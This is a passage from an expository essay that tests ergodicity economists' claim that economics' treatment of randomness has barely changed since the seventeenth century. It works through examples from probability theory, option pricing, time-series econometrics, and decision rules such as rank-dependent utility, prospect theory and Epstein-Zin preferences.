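Davidson and Arthur attack assumptions that economists made in the twentieth century, but Peters traces the problem to the seventeenth. In his 2012 lecture at Gresham College, he said that economics has used probabilities since the 1650s and "retains its original concepts of randomness to the present day". In his slides *Only time will tell*, Peters (2015) says mainstream economics went "down a dead-end" in the seventeenth century, and in a 2019 article he calls the core mistake 350 years old. In the Aeon essay *How ergodicity reimagines economics for the benefit of us all*, Buchanan (2019) blames a "mostly forgotten centuries-old choice in mathematical thinking".

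In a later article on insurance, Peters makes the more modest claim that economists who write about randomness almost always use expected values and rarely use time averages. That could be true even if the rest of the mathematics had changed. His colleague Adamou had already written in *Faulty maths didn't cause the crisis* that many economic models, such as those of share prices and national growth, are non-ergodic.

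In the 1870s, it would have been fair to say that economics' mathematics of randomness had barely changed since the seventeenth century. Poitras describes how the founders of modern economic theory borrowed from a kind of mechanics in which nothing is random, while Boltzmann was bringing probability into physics. William Stanley Jevons, one of those founders, wrote that to a perfect intelligence "nothing is uncertain".

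### What a probability is

Peters says that before the late nineteenth century, mathematicians handled chance by counting the favourable cases among all possible cases. Fermat did this with his 16 equally likely endings. Counting fails for a coin tossed forever, because there are infinitely many sequences of heads and tails and each has probability zero.

In 1933 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov based probability on axioms instead of counting. Probabilities are never negative, and the probability that some outcome occurs is 1. If events cannot happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, even for an infinite list of events. A set of sequences can then have a positive probability although each sequence in it has probability zero, much as a line has a length although each point on it has length zero. This gives a precise meaning to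 saying that a player in the repeated coin toss loses about 5% a round with probability one. Economists now use the same axioms as Peters, and these still give an expected value of 3.5 for a single roll of a die.

Economists also widened the range of things that can have a probability. Ramsey had shown how to infer probabilities from bets, and in 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage built a full theory of choice on the idea. On this view, a person can assign a probability to a new drug passing its trial, even though nobody can count cases or run the trial again.

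Kay doubts that bets reveal beliefs so neatly, because a person who offers a bet may know more than the person who takes it. He calls this the Guys and Dolls problem, after the gambler whose father warns him about strangers who bet that the jack of spades will squirt cider in his ear. Someone who refuses to bet either way may be suspicious of the offer. This is a good objection to Savage, but Savage's theory dates from the twentieth century, so the claim that little has changed is false for probability.

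### Models of change over time

The claim is even less accurate about random processes. In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier modelled prices on the Paris exchange as a random walk. Peters, in his history of the subject for the London Mathematical Laboratory, suggests that this may be the first non-ergodic model in economics. Economists mostly ignored Bachelier until the 1950s, so the critics can fairly point to half a century of neglect. Because a random walk can take a share price below zero, economists then replaced his fixed price changes with changes proportional to the price, which gave them geometric Brownian motion.

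Poitras and Heaney (2015), in *Classical Ergodicity and Modern Portfolio Theory*, describe how Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton used Itô's calculus in 1973 to price options, such as the right to buy a share later at a price agreed now. Suppose a share costs $100 and next month will be worth $120 with a probability of 60%, or $90 otherwise. The right to buy it next month for $100 will then be worth $20 or nothing, so its expected value is $12.

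Yet anyone can produce the same payoffs for less. Ignoring interest, they can borrow $60, add $6.67 of their own and buy two thirds of a share. If the price rises, the holding is worth $80, which leaves $20 after they repay the loan. If it falls, the holding is worth $60, which exactly covers the debt. The option should therefore cost $6.67, whatever the true chance of a rise, and someone who sold it for $12 could copy it and keep $5.33 without risk. Traders can also get $6.67 from Pascal's formula for expected value by using a one-third chance of a rise, even if nobody believes that is the true chance, but the argument for the price rests on copying the option.

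Other researchers found faults in geometric Brownian motion itself. In 1963 the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot reported that large changes in cotton prices were far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Under geometric Brownian motion, an index with a volatility of 20% a year would have a crash like that of 19 October 1987 less than once in 10⁷³ trading days. If the chance of a fall instead shrinks with the cube of its size, falls of 20% or more are a thousand times rarer than falls of 2% or more. An index with five falls of 2% or more a year would then have a crash on that scale about once in 200 years.

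Mandelbrot proposed even heavier tails than these, with infinite variance. In his model, the average change in the logarithm of the price settles down over time, so one investor has a finite long-run growth rate, while the expected price is infinite at every future date. The gap between the two averages is wider than in the coin toss. Later studies mostly found that share returns have finite variance, but heavy tails have remained a standard finding.

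In 1982 Robert Engle modelled British inflation by letting the typical size of the next surprise depend on the size of recent ones. If the variance of next quarter's surprise is 0.5 plus half the square of this quarter's, the next surprise is typically about 0.7 points after a quarter with no surprise and about 2.2 points after a surprise of 3 points. Calm and turbulent periods therefore come in clusters, as they do in financial markets.

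The same year, Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser asked whether the American economy returns to a fixed trend after a recession. Suppose output normally grows by 2% a year and a recession leaves it 5% below its trend. If the trend is fixed, output should grow faster than 2% until it catches up. If the series has a unit root, meaning that shocks never fade, forecasters should expect 2% growth a year from the lower level. Nelson and Plosser could not reject a unit root in 13 of their 14 series. Output with a unit root is not ergodic, though its yearly changes may be. Economists have argued about this distinction ever since, and it is close to the one Peters draws between wealth and changes in wealth.

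### Where economists do assume ergodicity

Economists usually have only one history to learn from. Britto (2026) explains in *Likelihood-Based Ergodicity Transformations in Time Series Analysis* that ergodicity lets them infer the probabilities behind that history from its time averages. In Farmer's example, somebody secretly changes the coin before every toss, so the share of heads so far gives no information about the next toss.

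Poitras finds that economists took over the assumption of ergodicity along with their statistical methods, often without naming it, when they added random errors with stable probabilities to models that had been free of chance. Some of the pioneers were in a good position to recognize the assumption. Jan Tinbergen, who built early statistical models of whole economies, wrote a doctoral thesis in physics strongly influenced by Paul Ehrenfest, whose 1911 survey had linked the ergodic hypothesis to the two averages. In 1953 Herman Wold and Lars Juréen explained the role of ergodicity in estimating demand for goods.

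Kirstein complains that ergodicity is missing from the economics curriculum. This is probably true of first-year courses, but Britto takes his definition of the term from a standard graduate textbook, James Hamilton's *Time Series Analysis* (1994).

Economists also routinely transform their data before averaging. To study an economy that grows by compounding, they take the change in the logarithm of output, which is Peters's ergodicity transformation for multiplicative dynamics. Britto's method chooses the transformation from the data by trying different powers of a series, from the logarithm to the untransformed series, and picking the one whose changes look most like independent draws from a single bell curve. In simulations it recovers the logarithm for geometric Brownian motion. It works poorly on additive series whose starting level is large compared with their swings, because the logarithm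 is almost a straight line over the range of such a series. On a database of 248 American economic series, Britto reports some improvement over the usual transformations.

He is wrong to say that a simple average of percentage changes does not settle for geometric Brownian motion. It does, because the percentage changes are independent and have the same distribution in every period. In the repeated coin toss, they average 5% both over time for one player and across many players. Percentage changes are therefore ergodic, but their average gives the wrong growth rate for a lone player because, unlike changes in the logarithm of wealth, they do not add up over time.

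*Time is limited on the road to asymptopia* (2022) points out that taking changes does not guarantee ergodicity either. If half of all countries had a long-run growth rate of 1% and the other half 3%, a long record for one country would show only that country's rate, as with the two trick dice. According to Poitras, the econometrician David Hendry called it "a deep issue" whether the economy is ergodic after any suitable transformation.

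Economists also use the ergodicity assumption in models they solve by computer. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that ergodicity justifies averaging over a long simulation of an economy instead of over all the states it could be in. *Seeking Ergodicity in Dynamic Economies* (Kamihigashi and Stachurski, 2014) notes that many commonly used models fail the classical conditions for this, and gives weaker conditions under which the averages still converge. *The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth* (2019) proves ergodicity for a model of household saving, provided that returns do not grow too fast and that enough people move between rich and poor. This work treats ergodicity as something to prove, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that economists assume it indiscriminately.

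Even researchers who study non-ergodic economies can still confuse the two averages. In 2023 Bouchaud and Farmer published a model in which people bet against each other on public events, so that wealth flows to those who thought the actual outcome likely. They simulated a million family lines for 300 years and reported a Gini coefficient of 0.70, on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same wealth, to close to 1, when one person has everything. Toda (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*, found that their program averaged each family line's wealth over 250 dates and then measured the inequality between those averages.

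At a single date, the Gini coefficient is 0.88, and median wealth is half a per cent of the average instead of 39%. A family line may be rich in one generation and poor in a later one, so averaging over time hides much of the inequality. When Toda lengthened the simulation from 50 years to 1,000, inequality between the time averages fell from 0.76 to 0.57, while inequality at a single date showed no such trend. The error came from using a time average where an average across people was needed.

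The critics are therefore right that economists rely on ergodicity, but wrong about where they do so. Economists need it, or something like it, to estimate probabilities from one history, but not to rank gambles with known odds. The assumption does most harm when the rules of the economy change. Some newer methods allow for limited change. *Estimating dynamic models by matching random features* (2026), for instance, lets the process vary over time as long as it has a limiting distribution. Davidson's doubts concern processes that have no such distribution.

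### Rules for choosing

The modest claim looks strongest for theories of decision. On his Santa Fe Institute page, Peters lists the usual responses to the failure of expected value: people misperceive money or probabilities, are irrational, do not optimise, or want things other than wealth. He objects that economists still assume people optimise the expected value of something.

Allais's choices show why economists changed the rule. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of $1 million at 1. Preferring a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million and an 89% chance of $1 million then requires the utility of $5 million to be below 1.1. Preferring a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million requires that utility to be above 1.1.

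Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, removes the conflict by making the weight of each outcome depend on its rank from best to worst. A simple version squares the chance of getting at least a given amount. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. In the first pair, the gamble's 99% chance of at least $1 million counts as 0.9801, and its 10% chance of a further unit of utility counts as 0.01. The gamble is therefore worth 0.9901, less than the certain $1 million, which is worth 1. In the second pair, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, more than the 11% chance of $1 million, which is worth 0.0121.

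Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, from 1979, values gains and losses relative to a starting point instead of valuing final wealth, and gives losses about twice the weight of gains. It also distorts each probability separately, which can overvalue gambles with many prizes. If a 10% chance counts as 19%, a gamble with ten equally likely prizes from $100 to $109 looks better than a certain $110. Kahneman and Tversky switched to rank-dependent weights in 1992. Quiggin (2020), in *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, connects such weights with repeated risk-taking, because someone who keeps taking small risks of disaster will very probably suffer one. He believes he made this argument in the 1980s, though he could not find where, and he says he had not followed all the details of Peters's case.

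Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example concerns unknown odds. A bag holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think there are fewer than 30 black balls. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think there are more than 30. No single probability of drawing black fits both choices. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that people consider a range of probabilities and judge each bet by the worst of them. Red is then better than black, because there may be no black balls. "Black or yellow" is better than "red or yellow", because it is sure to have 60 winning balls while "red or yellow" may have only 30.

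The table applies these rules to a single toss of the standard coin for a player with $100. It uses a version of prospect theory in which losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and probabilities are not distorted. In the last row, the player knows only that the chance of heads is between 40% and 60%.

| Rule | Calculation | Value of the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | ½ × $150 + ½ × $60 | $105.00 |
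| Logarithmic utility | average of ln 150 and ln 60 | $94.87 |
| Rank-dependent, squared chances | $60 + ¼ × $90 | $82.50 |
| Prospect theory | ½ × 50 − ½ × 2.25 × 40 = −20, as bad as a certain loss of $8.89 | $91.11 |
| Worst of several probabilities | 0.4 × $150 + 0.6 × $60 | $96.00 |

The player should keep the $100 under every rule except expected value, even though each rule covers only one toss. The rules differ in how they set the weights and value the outcomes, but each still adds up weighted outcomes at one moment.

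Time has a larger role in recursive preferences, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in 1989 from the work of Kreps and Porteus. In the standard model, η measures both how much a person dislikes risk and how much they dislike uneven spending over the years. Epstein and Zin use a separate number for each.

Suppose a person spends either $50,000 or $100,000 a year, decided by one coin toss today for all future years or by a new toss each year. The standard model gives both arrangements the same value, because the odds in any given year are the same. With risk aversion of η = 5, each is as good as a guaranteed $58,600 a year. Now suppose the person has the same risk aversion but tolerates uneven spending over time as someone with logarithmic utility would. If they discount the future by 3% a year and the model has no final date, the single toss is still worth $58,600 a year, but the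 yearly tosses are worth about $70,200. This person cares whether luck evens out within one life, which comes close to what Peters says economics leaves out. Finance researchers widely use these preferences to explain share and bond prices. At each date, though, the person still takes a weighted average over what might happen next.

Peters's modest claim is therefore fair, with a few exceptions. Banks, for instance, have long used value at risk, the loss they should exceed on only, say, 1% of days. It is a cut-off and involves no average. But it doesn't show how bad the worst days are, and in 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, adopted rules that replace it with the average loss on the worst days.

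Averaging is not wrong just because economists have used it for so long. Someone who accepts the independence axiom has a reason to average utilities, and those who reject it have other rules to choose from. Peters's own criterion averages the change in a function of wealth, and he wrote in his 2019 article that careful thinking leads to nearly the same expressions "whether we use the tools of 1738 or those of today". The more serious problem is that an analyst can apply any of these rules to one gamble at a time and forget that the results will compound.

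### Textbooks and public projects

Introductory textbooks have changed least. A typical chapter on risk teaches only expected value and a utility function to explain why people buy insurance. Students usually see a gamble taken once, and can finish the chapter without learning that a favourable bet can ruin someone who repeats it.

Governments often use expected values without a utility function. Circular A-4, the 2003 American guidance on assessing regulations, tells agencies in general to assume that society is neutral towards risk. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind had given a reason for this in 1970. Suppose a public project could turn out $500 million better or worse than expected, with equal chances, and 100 million taxpayers share the result equally. Each ends up $5 better or worse off than expected. If every taxpayer has $50,000 and logarithmic utility, the risk is as bad for each of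 them as losing a fortieth of a cent, or $25,000 in total. The expected value is a good guide here because the taxpayers actually share the risk.

The reasoning fails when a few people bear the loss. Suppose each household in a valley has $150,000 and faces a 1% chance each year of a flood that would destroy $100,000 of it. The expected damage is $1,000 per household a year. Under either the growth criterion or logarithmic utility, an uninsured household should be willing to pay about $1,640 a year to remove the risk. Counting only expected damage would therefore undervalue a flood wall by nearly 40%, unless the households are insured or the government compensates them after a flood.
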